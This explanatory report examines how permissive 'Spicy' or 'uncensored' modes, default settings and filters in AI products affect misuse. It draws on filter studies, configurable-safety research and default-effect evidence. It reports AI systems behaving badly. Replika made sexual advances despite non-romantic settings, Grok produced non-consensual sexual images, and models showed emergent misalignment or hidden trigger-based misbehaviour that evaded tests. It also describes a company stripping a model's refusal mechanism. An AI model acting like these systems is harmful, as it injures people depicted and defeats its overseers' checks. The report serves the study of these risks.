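# How permissive modes in generative AI products, their names and their default settings affect misuse

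## What permissive modes are and how they could affect misuse

A permissive mode is a setting in which an AI product produces content that it otherwise refuses or blocks. Companies offer such modes under names like "Spicy", "Mature" or "uncensored", usually so that adults can make sexual or violent material. Critics worry that these modes also increase misuse, meaning requests for content that harms someone or breaks the law, and outputs that fulfil those requests.

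Users of Grok Imagine, for example, pick a mode from a menu when they turn a still picture into a short video. Grok Imagine is the image and video generator that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot, Grok. The launch version had four modes: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. Muapi, a company that resells access to the tool, lists Normal, Fun and Spicy in its documentation, *Grok Imagine Image to Video*, with Normal as the default.

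A user who picks Spicy may have wanted explicit material all along and now knows where to get it. The word itself may have suggested a request they would not otherwise have made. Or they may type exactly what they would have typed under Normal, and the software fulfils a request it would have refused in that mode. These possibilities have different consequences for misuse, and a count of explicit videos cannot distinguish between them. Few researchers have tested such switches directly, so much of the relevant evidence comes from other products with defaults, names and entry checks, such as web browsers, cars, games and pension plans.

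### The parts of a permissive mode

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user asking for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The recommended reply declines the explicit part and tells a suggestive story instead. Whether that fulfils the request is a judgement call that affects the measured compliance rate, the share of requests of a given kind that a system fulfils.

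A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that scores requests or outputs for harm and blocks those above a threshold. Users often cannot tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. The company behind AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which an AI writes the story, explains the difference to players who are still turned down on the game's most permissive setting. If a popup appears, the game's filter for sexual content involving minors has been triggered, sometimes by mistake. If the story breaks off with an apology, the underlying model has refused because of its training, which the game's setting cannot change. The company suggests trying again, adding a line to the instructions or changing models.

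The system prompt contains the operator's instructions to the model and is placed before the user's message, though users may never see it. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with fixed "root" rules at the top, followed by its own system-level rules and messages, then instructions from the developer who built the application, and then those from the user. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule against erotica is at the system level, so OpenAI can lift it for some users, for instance by age, but users can't lift it by asking. A company that wants to offer a permissive mode needs some rules it can lift in this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which it describes as "overridable starting points".

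The remaining terms concern what the user sees. A toggle is the control that turns a permissive mode on or off. A preset is a ready-made style option that adds instructions the user didn't write. Most presets are harmless. Adobe's *Use style presets for video generation*, for example, shows one prompt, about a rabbit running across a blue-green background, rendered in 2D, 3D, anime and stop-motion styles. The default state is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. The label is the name and short description the product gives a mode.

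A gate is a step users must complete before they can use the mode, such as an age check, a payment or a warning. AI Dungeon asks players to confirm that they are at least 18 before they turn on its Mature setting. xAI required payment for Grok's "spicy" mode, at least at first. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* describes a launch for paying subscribers only.

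### Four kinds of control

AI Dungeon lets players set the AI's content level to Safe, Moderate or Mature. The default is Safe, and the setting applies to every game on the account, whatever the scenario's rating. A player on Safe can open a scenario rated Mature, but the AI will leave out the mature content.

Some account-level switches instead make a product stricter. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that is on by default for teenagers' accounts and turns off automatically once OpenAI identifies the account holder as an adult. Venice.ai's *Change Log* (2025) records that the chatbot and image service added an account-wide "Safe Venice" mode for paying users, with a four-digit PIN to turn it on or off. In both products the permissive mode is the state with the switch off, and it may have no name.

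Grok's Spicy option is in the same category as style presets and personas (characters whose manner the chatbot adopts). Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes a flirtatious avatar that strips on command and a chatbot that switches between "sexy" and "unhinged" modes. The user chooses such an option for a single video or conversation, from a menu that also includes ordinary ones.

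By contrast, developers who build applications on Gemini, Google's family of models, can set a separate filter threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The strictest threshold blocks anything with even a low probability of being unsafe, and the loosest blocks only content with a high probability. Developers can also turn the filters off, which is the default setting for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

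Google's reasoning for that default is that its models are already safe enough for most uses without an extra filter. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that no developer can disable. The adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, a sentence saying a robot "punched me" may be rated more likely to be unsafe than one saying it "slashed me up", though many people would consider the slashing more severe. A developer who loosens the threshold therefore has no guarantee that only mild material will get through. For its image generator, Imagen, Google warns in *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* that a threshold blocking only high-probability content "might increase objectionable content".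 A separate setting controls whether Imagen may depict people.

Finally, a company can sell a whole product as uncensored. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company took GLM-5.3, whose weights its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published, and removed the internal mechanism that produces refusals. A spokesperson told Wright that the product still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and it cannot make images or video.

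These controls differ in what researchers can learn from them. A researcher with the logs could compare a person's requests before and after that person changes an account-level switch. People using an application usually cannot see the developer's threshold, so a change in outputs right after the developer moves it probably comes from the filter and has little to do with any label. An uncensored product has no ordinary mode for comparison. Its customers chose it because it refuses less, so their requests would probably look unusual even if the product did not influence them.

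### Adult content and misuse

Three requests help to separate legal adult content from misuse.

One use of a permissive mode is to write erotic fiction about invented adults. The story depicts no real person, and an adult who asks for it is not asking for anything that harms someone. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred such fiction by default, but the company wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. If a child reads the story, the problem is the child's access to it, which the age gate should prevent.

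A sexualised picture of a named person is non-consensual sexual imagery if it is made or shared without that person's consent, whatever the age of the user who requests it. In the same passage about a grown-up mode, OpenAI promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That line is hard to enforce because a name and a photograph do not show whether the person agreed. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Grok's present owner, alleging that the spicy mode produced sexual images of real people, including children, without consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The two attorneys general argue that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

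The last request is for instructions for causing serious harm, such as a recipe for a weapon or a dangerous drug. OpenAI prohibits its models from giving detailed, actionable steps, and this is a root-level rule, which no system message, developer or user can change. The models may explain in general terms what methamphetamine is, for example, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations. An age check makes no difference, because no mode can unlock these instructions for adults.

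However, permissive modes relax different rules in different products. A mode that loosens only the rules on erotica should not change how the product handles the other two requests. But Google's developer panel offers the same range of thresholds for "dangerous" content as for sexual content, and Abliteration advertises its model for offensive hacking work that other models refuse. Evidence about "Spicy" modes is therefore of little use for judging "uncensored" ones, even though both labels imply fewer refusals.

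The same distinction matters for usage figures. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that "NSFW" (not safe for work) uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This figure measures adult content, so it includes both a story about two invented lovers and a fake nude of a real person. If a million adults took up writing erotica while the number of fake nudes stayed the same, the NSFW share would rise, but the misuse share would fall because there would be more requests in total. The misuse share can also fall while the number of victims grows. The request mix, meaning the share of each kind of request among all those users send, is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the totals are also available.

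Still, allowing erotic stories or pictures can make a product worse at refusing fake nudes, even if nobody asks for more of them than before. A product that blocks all nudity does not need to determine whether a naked figure is real, consenting or of age. Once it allows nudity, its filters have to make those distinctions for every picture, and they will make some mistakes. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, similarly told Business Insider that a company that draws no hard line at unpleasant material faces a more complex problem with "more gray areas".

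### A formula for harmful outputs

A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

**Harmful outputs = N × [s·q1·c1 + (1−s)·q0·c0]**

N is the number of users over some period, and s is the share of them in the permissive mode. The number of misuse requests per user is q, and the compliance rate on those requests is c, with 1 marking the permissive mode and 0 the ordinary mode. The first product inside the brackets is the contribution of users in the permissive mode, and the second is the contribution of everyone else. The formula does not include legal adult content.

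The formula is best applied to one kind of misuse at a time, because a mode may raise compliance with requests for fake nudes without changing compliance with requests for weapon recipes. A "request" here means everything that reaches the model, including what a preset adds, because a user may type something innocent and the preset may add the instruction that makes the output harmful.

If q1 is higher than q0, there are two possible reasons. A selection effect is a difference that arises because different people choose the two modes: those who already wanted harmful material go where they expect to get it. A behavioural effect is a change that the mode causes in what the same person asks for. Rearranging the formula shows why it matters which of them is at work:

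**Harmful outputs = N × [c0·(s·q1 + (1−s)·q0) + s·q1·(c1−c0)]**

The expression in round brackets after c0 is the average number of misuse requests per user across the whole product. Pure selection doesn't change that average, because it only moves the same requests from one mode to the other, so it increases harm only if the permissive mode fulfils more of them than the other mode would (c1 > c0). A behavioural effect raises the average, so it adds harmful outputs even when both modes refuse misuse equally often, unless they refuse all of it.

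The default state mainly affects s, since people who never open the settings stay in the mode the company chose. The label can affect s by attracting some users and putting others off, and it can affect q1 if it gives people ideas about what to ask for. A gate lowers s by turning some users away, though those who pass it may have a higher q1 than those who give up. It can also lower N through displacement, the movement of users or requests to another product when one becomes stricter. Some of the harm then continues in places the formula doesn't count. The system behind the switch, meaning the model, its system prompt and its filters, determines c1 and c0. A company that keeps c1 close to zero for misuse can allow a large s without producing many harmful outputs in the permissive mode.

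## What changes inside the system when the mode is switched on

Turning on a permissive mode usually changes several parts of the system at once. It can alter the instructions the model receives, the model that answers and the filters around it, and each change has its own effect on the compliance rate.

### One request, two settings

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for an explicit love scene between two fictional characters. Products differ, and companies seldom publish every step in how they process a request, but there are typically six.

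First, the application reads the flags on the account, such as whether the switch is on and whether the company has confirmed the user's age. These flags select the settings for the later steps but don't change the text directly.

The application then assembles the system prompt. When the mode is on, the prompt may permit explicit sexual scenes instead of limiting them to suggestive ones. A preset's text is also added at this step, which is how Grok's "Spicy" preset could produce nudity that nobody had requested. Root-level rules, such as OpenAI's ban on instructions for weapons, stay in force whether the mode is on or off.

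The third step is the choice of model. A company can send requests from the permissive mode to a separate model, or attach a small set of extra weights to the ordinary one. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents a system for the second approach, in which an operator selects the safety policies that should apply and a second network generates the matching weights.

A filter then scores the request. A permissive mode can raise the score at which this filter blocks, drop a category such as sexual content, or skip the check. Some newer filters accept different settings with each request. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that takes a list of active categories and a sensitivity between 0 and 1. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another that has more than 80 built-in types of risk and lets an operator narrow or widen its rules or add new ones.

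If the request passes, the model generates a reply. It may still refuse what its developer trained it to refuse, even after the prompt or filter changes, as happens on AI Dungeon's Mature setting. Last, an output filter scores the finished text or picture. A company can loosen this filter for nudity while keeping it strict for child sexual abuse material.

Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI systems in use in *Beyond Training* and concluded that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes controls inside the model but can leave those outside it in place. A company that builds its permissive mode by fine-tuning therefore has good reason to keep its fixed limits in filters outside the model as well.

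The compliance rate for a misuse request is the product of what happens at the last three steps:

**c = a × g × b**

Here a is the share of misuse requests that pass the request filter, g is the share of those that the model fulfils, and b is the share of the resulting outputs that pass the output filter. The account flag, the system prompt and the choice of model affect c by changing these three numbers. A mode that loosens only the output filter raises b, but c stays close to zero if g is close to zero.

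### What a filter threshold lets through

Many filters grade content by severity. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial filter, scores sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm separately on four levels (Safe, Low, Medium and High). The threshold is the lowest level the filter blocks, so "Low" is the strictest setting and "High" is the loosest short of turning the filter off. Gemini's adjustable filters instead use the probability that content is harmful.

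In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade 1,250 chatbot replies on the Azure scale. The annotators rated 1,109 replies Safe, 95 Low, 39 Medium and 7 High. A filter that always agreed with them would treat those replies as follows.

| Threshold | Levels blocked | Levels shown | Replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, Medium, High | Safe | 1,109 |
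| Medium | Medium, High | Safe, Low | 1,204 |
| High | High | Safe, Low, Medium | 1,243 |
| Off | None | All | 1,250 |

One reply explained how a thumbscrew crushes fingers and breaks bones. The annotators rated it Medium for violence, so this perfect filter would show it only at the High threshold or with the filter off. A list of fetish dating apps, rated High for sexual content, would appear only with the filter off. A rebuttal of a prejudiced remark about Hindus' intelligence, rated Safe, would appear at every setting.

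Moving the threshold changes how much a real filter blocks, but the filter separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones much less accurately than the four labels suggest. At the Medium threshold, Azure's filter blocked 120 of the replies but caught only 16 of the 46 that annotators had rated Medium or High. Annotators had rated the other 104 blocked replies Safe or Low, including the rebuttal. At the High threshold, the reported percentages imply that the filter blocked 22 or 23 replies and missed all seven that annotators had rated High.

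Severity also doesn't measure consent. The dating apps harm nobody, yet they rank above a mildly sexualised picture of a real colleague, which might well score Low. Hu and colleagues count any reply rated Medium or High as harmful, so their harm figures include some legal adult content as well as misuse.

### Where the filter sits

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a company should check the request, the reply or both, and what should happen after the filter flags something. Annotators wrote 1,250 single-message English prompts about sex, hate, violence or self-harm. The researchers sent 289 of them to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1, with no system prompt and no outside filter. They then worked out what a user would have received under each arrangement with the filter's threshold at Medium.

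The two main measures were usefulness, which is the share of all prompts that end with a relevant, non-harmful reply on the user's screen, and harmful exposure, which is the share that end with a harmful reply on the screen.

| Arrangement | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0.00% |
| Filter on requests | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Filter on replies | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
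| Filter on both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Filter on replies, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

The request filter reduces usefulness so much partly because, in the study, a refusal counts as useful if it addresses the user's topic and suggests a safer alternative, but a standard block message does not. Annotators rated 618 of the prompts harmful, and the model still gave non-harmful replies to 581 of them. Blocking the harmful prompts in advance therefore mostly replaced considered refusals with standard block messages.

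The same figures allow a rough comparison between the filters and the model's own training. Turning off both filters would raise the number of harmful replies users see from 12 to 46. If the model had also given a harmful reply to every harmful prompt, users would have seen more than 600. A permissive mode that swaps or retrains the model can therefore raise the compliance rate much more than one that only changes a filter threshold.

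Under the rewriting arrangement, a small model turns each flagged reply into a safer answer or a refusal that fits the request, and the filter checks the result again. Of the 120 flagged replies, 117 reached the user after rewriting, and annotators rated all of them safe and relevant. Exposure to harmful replies didn't fall, because the 30 remaining harmful replies had never triggered the filter.

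Rewriting can also hide how much a restrictive setting withholds. The list of fetish dating apps became general advice about communities for "alternative lifestyles" that named no apps, yet it still counted as useful. When the researchers reviewed 109 rewritten outputs, they found that some replies on topics close to self-harm no longer included the crisis hotlines from the original. Comparing two modes only by counting refusals would miss these changes.

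The annotators wrote many harmful prompts on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. But the arrangements ranked in the same order on other data. On 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to chatbots, with GPT-5 and a different filter, usefulness was 92.55% with a reply filter and 84.31% with a request filter. Harmful exposure, as graded by other AI models, was 0.62% and 0.28% respectively. In a replay of 150,454 real inputs, removing the request filter raised the harmful share of displayed replies only from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, according to automatic labels. All of these tests used single text messages, so they don't cover long conversations or pictures.

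### Safety policies supplied at run time

A company can also change only the written rules and leave the weights and filters alone. In 2023, Mistral AI published an optional safety prompt with its Mistral 7B model and reported that, with the prompt, the model declined all 175 of the company's harmful test questions. Developers who did not want the refusals could leave the prompt out. The prompt asked the model in general terms to be careful, while more recent researchers have trained models to follow detailed policies that vary by operator.

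In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) put a written policy at the start of the system prompt. Their example policy for a game developer permits blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. To train a model to follow such policies, they had other models generate replies under many of them and gave each reply an error score. They added a small error for risky content that the policy permitted, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for forbidden content. Training therefore favoured permitted risky content most, then refusal, then forbidden content.

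The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and measured how often each gave helpful replies that followed the policy and helpful replies that broke it. The ordinary model, with the policy only in its prompt, scored 23.7% for replies that followed the policy and 2.0% for replies that broke it. It still mostly refused what the policy allowed. A version whose refusals the researchers had removed did worse on both measures, at 15.8% and 34.3%. The specially trained model scored 52.0% and 5.2%.

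The trained model's figures were 42.8% and 8.0% on policies involving weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Human judges also found a breach rate of 8.0% on a separate set of 200 requests. The model did worst on mixed requests, such as one for a story with a permitted fight scene and a forbidden sex scene, which is a weakness in a mode that is supposed to unlock only one kind of content.

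Zhang and colleagues wanted operators, not end users, to supply these policies, after a review by the model's provider. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, instead trained part of the policy into the model so that nobody could switch it off. Their model, PACT, first compares a request with a fixed list of critical risks, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism and chemical weapons. If the request matches one, the model refuses or redirects the user without applying the operator's policy. Otherwise the operator's policy determines whether the model complies.

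PACT followed permissions well, scoring 0.885 on requests the operator had chosen to allow, compared with 0.541 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The scale runs from −1 to 1 and combines safety and helpfulness. The fixed list was less reliable than the design implies. A rule that exists only in a model's training makes safe replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. When requests matched the list, 99.4% of replies were safe on the researchers' own test, but only 83.3% were safe on Zhang and colleagues' set, which contained few matching requests.

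Si and colleagues also tested TinyR1-Safety-8B, an earlier model with a single switch for all content. The share of unsafe replies to six sets of harmful prompts rose from 3.3% in its cautious mode to 37.6% in its more compliant mode, more than eleven times as high, with the same weights. This is one of the most direct measurements of a permissive switch in the research, but it concerns a research model, and the prompts came from safety tests designed to provoke harmful replies.

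### Whether loosening one category loosens others

A mode that allows erotica would be more worrying if it also made the model more willing to help with fraud or weapons. Research on configurable systems suggests that this spillover can be small when the change is limited to one named category.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to judge whether replies comply with a written policy. Under a strict policy, the model rated 84.3% of replies that broke a given rule as unsafe. When the researchers replaced that rule with an explicit permission, the share fell by 70.8 percentage points, while ratings in other categories shifted by about 4 points. When they deleted the rule instead, the share fell by only 12.5 points, because the model still applied norms from its training. This model only judges replies,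 and a model that writes them may behave differently.

Pathmanathan and Huang switched off policies in pairs and counted how often the model's written reasoning still mentioned each one. In their larger model, switching off the misinformation and privacy policies cut mentions of them by 77% and 52%, while mentions of the sexual content policy hardly changed. Switching off the privacy and sexual content policies raised mentions of misinformation by about a third in the larger model but cut them by 20% in the smaller one. These side effects are too irregular to show a general loosening. Fewer mentions also do not necessarily mean more harmful replies. With the sexual content policy off, the model reasoned about it less, but its replies stayed safe because the underlying model already refused such requests.

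The effects of fine-tuning can spread well beyond the task being trained. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when models were trained on secure code, or on similar insecure code presented as teaching material.

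The teaching example suggests that the apparent intention behind the data matters more than the content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside a model. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on the same pattern of internal activity, a sort of bad character the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

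The form of the training data also affects whether misalignment spreads. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause this, but pairs of instructions and replies based on the same documents did. The resulting behaviour also varies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six harmful topics. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* reports that some versions described themselves as aligned while producing harmful replies, so a company can't check its permissive model by asking it whether it is aligned.

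The risk of emergent misalignment from a permissive mode depends on how the company builds it. Changing a filter threshold does not alter the model, so it cannot cause emergent misalignment. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for the mode runs a much greater risk, particularly if the training data include replies that harm someone. The experiments on flawed code and bad advice leave open whether training on stories about consenting adults would have any such effect.

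A fine-tuned mode also needs its own safety tests. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models that misbehaved only in response to certain keywords or in a certain context, and general tests missed the problem. A company that runs its tests with the mode off could likewise miss problems that appear only when it is on.

A mode made only by a system prompt falls between these cases because the weights stay the same, but the text the model reads can still influence it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the answers appeared as documents to consult, but was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they appeared as examples of how the assistant behaves. Several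 other models showed no such difference.

A sentence that permits erotica contains no harmful examples, so this experiment gives little reason to think the sentence would corrupt the model's other behaviour. A long conversation in a permissive mode is closer to the experiment, because the model's earlier replies remain in its context. But Liu and colleagues found that a plain record of harmful assistant replies, with no cue to continue in the same way, produced misaligned answers only 3.9% of the time. A prompt can create this risk in some models, but permission alone does not seem to be enough.

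### When a restrictive setting does not hold

In the opposite failure, a user chooses the stricter setting and gets the content anyway. Luka's companion chatbot, Replika, lets users define their relationship with it, and some who had chosen a non-romantic one complained that it still made sexual advances.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app, posted between 2017 and 2023. They narrowed these to 35,105 negative reviews of moderate length and used GPT-3.5 to find complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. After removing 240 false matches by hand, they had 800 reviews. In 85 of these (10.6%), users described what the researchers call a breakdown of safety measures. This category includes chatbots that ignored the relationship setting or a command to stop, so fewer than 85 reviews describe an ignored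 setting.

The reviews can't show how often the setting failed, because people who leave negative reviews are not typical users, the researchers had no logs to confirm which setting was active, and GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints. The reviews do show that the problem came up repeatedly. The experiments on run-time policies make it plausible, since a setting that only adds an instruction works only when the model follows it. An output filter tied to the same setting could have caught some of the messages before they reached the user.

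These complaints mean we cannot assume that the ordinary mode's compliance rate, c0 in the previous section's formula, is zero just because the mode is labelled "friend" in a menu. The formula also leaves out cases like these, since it counts only harmful outputs that follow a misuse request, and these users had made none.

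## Why the default setting matters

The default setting mainly affects what share of users end up in the permissive mode. How much that changes misuse depends on which users keep the default.

### Three reasons people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier psychological research to explain why people stick with a preselected option. One reason is that keeping it takes less effort than finding and comparing others. People may also read the default as a recommendation, which makes it more effective when they trust whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so they judge the alternatives by what they would give up. Because losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains, this gives the default an advantage over an equally good alternative.

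These reasons hardly apply to someone determined to misuse the product. Suppose a man has decided to make a fake nude of his former partner, and the image generator's permissive mode is off by default. Opening a menu takes little effort compared with how much he wants the image. He isn't looking for the company's advice, and he has no attachment to a mode that blocks his request. He will look for the switch, so the default stops him only if he never learns that the permissive mode exists. If there is no switch, he may try another product.

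All three reasons apply to someone who uploads a friend's photo at a party and types a crude joke. If the ordinary mode refuses, this person has to learn that a permissive setting exists, find it and perhaps confirm their age. By then the joke may have lost its appeal. They may also take the refusal as a sign that the request is unacceptable. If the permissive mode is on by default, the picture appears within seconds, and the company seems to have approved of it.

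*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, on defaults that pre-selected the behaviour the researchers wanted to encourage. These defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was "trivial or nonexistent". The experiments did not involve AI products, but they suggest that a restrictive default would reduce impulsive misuse more than planned misuse.

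This example uses invented numbers to show how the two groups combine. Suppose a product has 100 determined misusers, who send 10 misuse requests each, and 10,000 casual users, who send 500 in total. The permissive mode fulfils half of all misuse requests and the ordinary mode fulfils 5%. The determined misusers always turn the permissive mode on, while 90% of casual users keep whichever mode is the default.

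| Permissive mode | Harmful outputs from determined users | Harmful outputs from casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | 500 | about 48 | about 548 |
| On by default | 500 | about 228 | about 728 |

In this example, changing the default multiplies casual users' harmful outputs by almost five but raises the total by only a third. This assumes that casual users who change the setting are no more inclined to misuse the product than those who leave it alone, and that the default doesn't affect what anyone asks for. If most misuse came from casual users, the default would matter much more.

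Companies also control how much effort it takes to change a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe how Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began to require a notarised statement. An AI company can put its permissive mode on the main screen or several menus deep. It can also make entry checks easier to pass, as when Grok's age check came with a birth year already selected.

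### How large default effects are

Organ donation is the best-known example. In a 2003 study, Johnson and Goldstein compared countries where people are donors unless they object with countries where they have to sign up. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that consent rates were in the high nineties, in percent, in the first group and only in the tens in the second. These rates measure registered or presumed consent, not transplants, and other differences between the countries may affect them.

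Johnson and Goldstein also ran an experiment that avoids the second problem. They asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new US state and to accept or change their donor status there. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, a short summary of the study, reports that 82% agreed to donate when they were donors unless they declined, compared with 42% under the other default. The choice was hypothetical, so the participants had little reason to think hard about it.

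Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, to estimate how much defaults affect choices. Each set compared an opt-out design, in which the option applies unless people decline it, with an opt-in design, in which people have to ask for it. The average difference was 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out design raised take-up by an average of 27 percentage points.

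Effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people took the option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples explained only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. AI product settings are probably closer to consumer choices, though none of the studies tested such settings.

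The researchers also had two people rate how strongly each of the three reasons for keeping a default would apply under each study's design. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. The result is therefore weak evidence about settings that a company has hidden several menus deep.

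The main dispute is about publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it with a method that estimates which results are missing from a set of studies. The method added eight results and raised the average effect to 0.80, which suggests that the missing effects were large. A second test found no significant bias, but the researchers warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

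Later work on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, gives more reason for doubt. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for missing studies in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval that included zero.

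That correction weakens the case for defaults less than the case for other nudges. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

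*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids publication bias by covering all the trials that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The nudges in these trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. This gap is a good reason to distrust published averages for nudges, but the units mostly tested letters, emails and other messages and hardly ever changed a default, so their results don't measure the effect of defaults.

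The finding that defaults can have large effects in some settings still holds. The average effect of 27 percentage points is much less certain. Even if it were correct, effects vary so much that it would be a poor guide to any particular product, so a company that wants to know what its own default does has to measure it.

### Filters on British home broadband

The closest comparison with large-scale data comes from broadband filters that block pornography and other adult material. In July 2013, the four largest British providers agreed with the government to offer every new customer one. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014) explains that customers setting up their connection saw a screen describing the filter, with the option to use it already ticked. The industry called this an "unavoidable choice" because customers could not skip the screen.

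Few customers kept the filter. ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) reports figures that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published that July. Take-up among new customers was 5% at BT, 8% at Sky and 4.3% at Virgin Media, which had shown the screen to only about a third of its new customers. Take-up at TalkTalk was 36%, up from 20% before it introduced the screen.

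In January 2015 Sky went further and began emailing customers who had joined before the filter existed, turning it on for anyone who did not reply. The account holder could change the setting or turn it off when someone in the household first tried to open a blocked site. Sky (2015), citing Ofcom, reported that 70% of the customers it had contacted used some form of filtering and 62% used parental controls. Fewer than 5% had responded to an earlier email that only offered the filter, according to Sky (2015). Sky made the filter automatic for new customers too in July 2016. About two thirds of the original group were still using it then, according to Sky (2016).

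| Customers | How the provider presented the filter | Take-up | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk, before the new screen | Customers chose it themselves | 20% | Ofcom, reported by ISPreview |
| New customers, 2014 | Unavoidable screen with "yes" ticked | BT 5%, Sky 8%, Virgin Media 4.3%, TalkTalk 36% | Ofcom, reported by ISPreview |
| Existing Sky customers, before 2015 | Email offering the filter | Under 5% responded | Sky |
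| Existing Sky customers, 2015 | On unless the customer declined | 62% parental controls, 70% any filtering | Ofcom, cited by Sky |
| The same Sky customers, 2016 | On unless the customer declined | About two thirds | Sky |

Sky's figures of 62% and 70% cover only the customers it contacted in its 2015 campaign, so they are not directly comparable with Ofcom's data, which covers new and existing subscribers together. ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015) reports Ofcom's data up to June 2015, when take-up was 30–40% at Sky, 14% at TalkTalk, 12.4% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT.

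BT and Sky both made the filter the default, but BT's ticked box had far less effect than Sky's automatic activation. The reason may be that BT's screen made people consider the filter, and most then decided against it, while Sky's customers could keep it without deciding anything. This fits the finding by White et al. that defaults lose their advantage when people take time over a choice. Sky said its rivals' customers ignored the choice or clicked "no" without thinking. Inattention alone can't explain why 95% of BT's new customers went without the filter, because a customer who ignores a ticked box ends up with the filter on.

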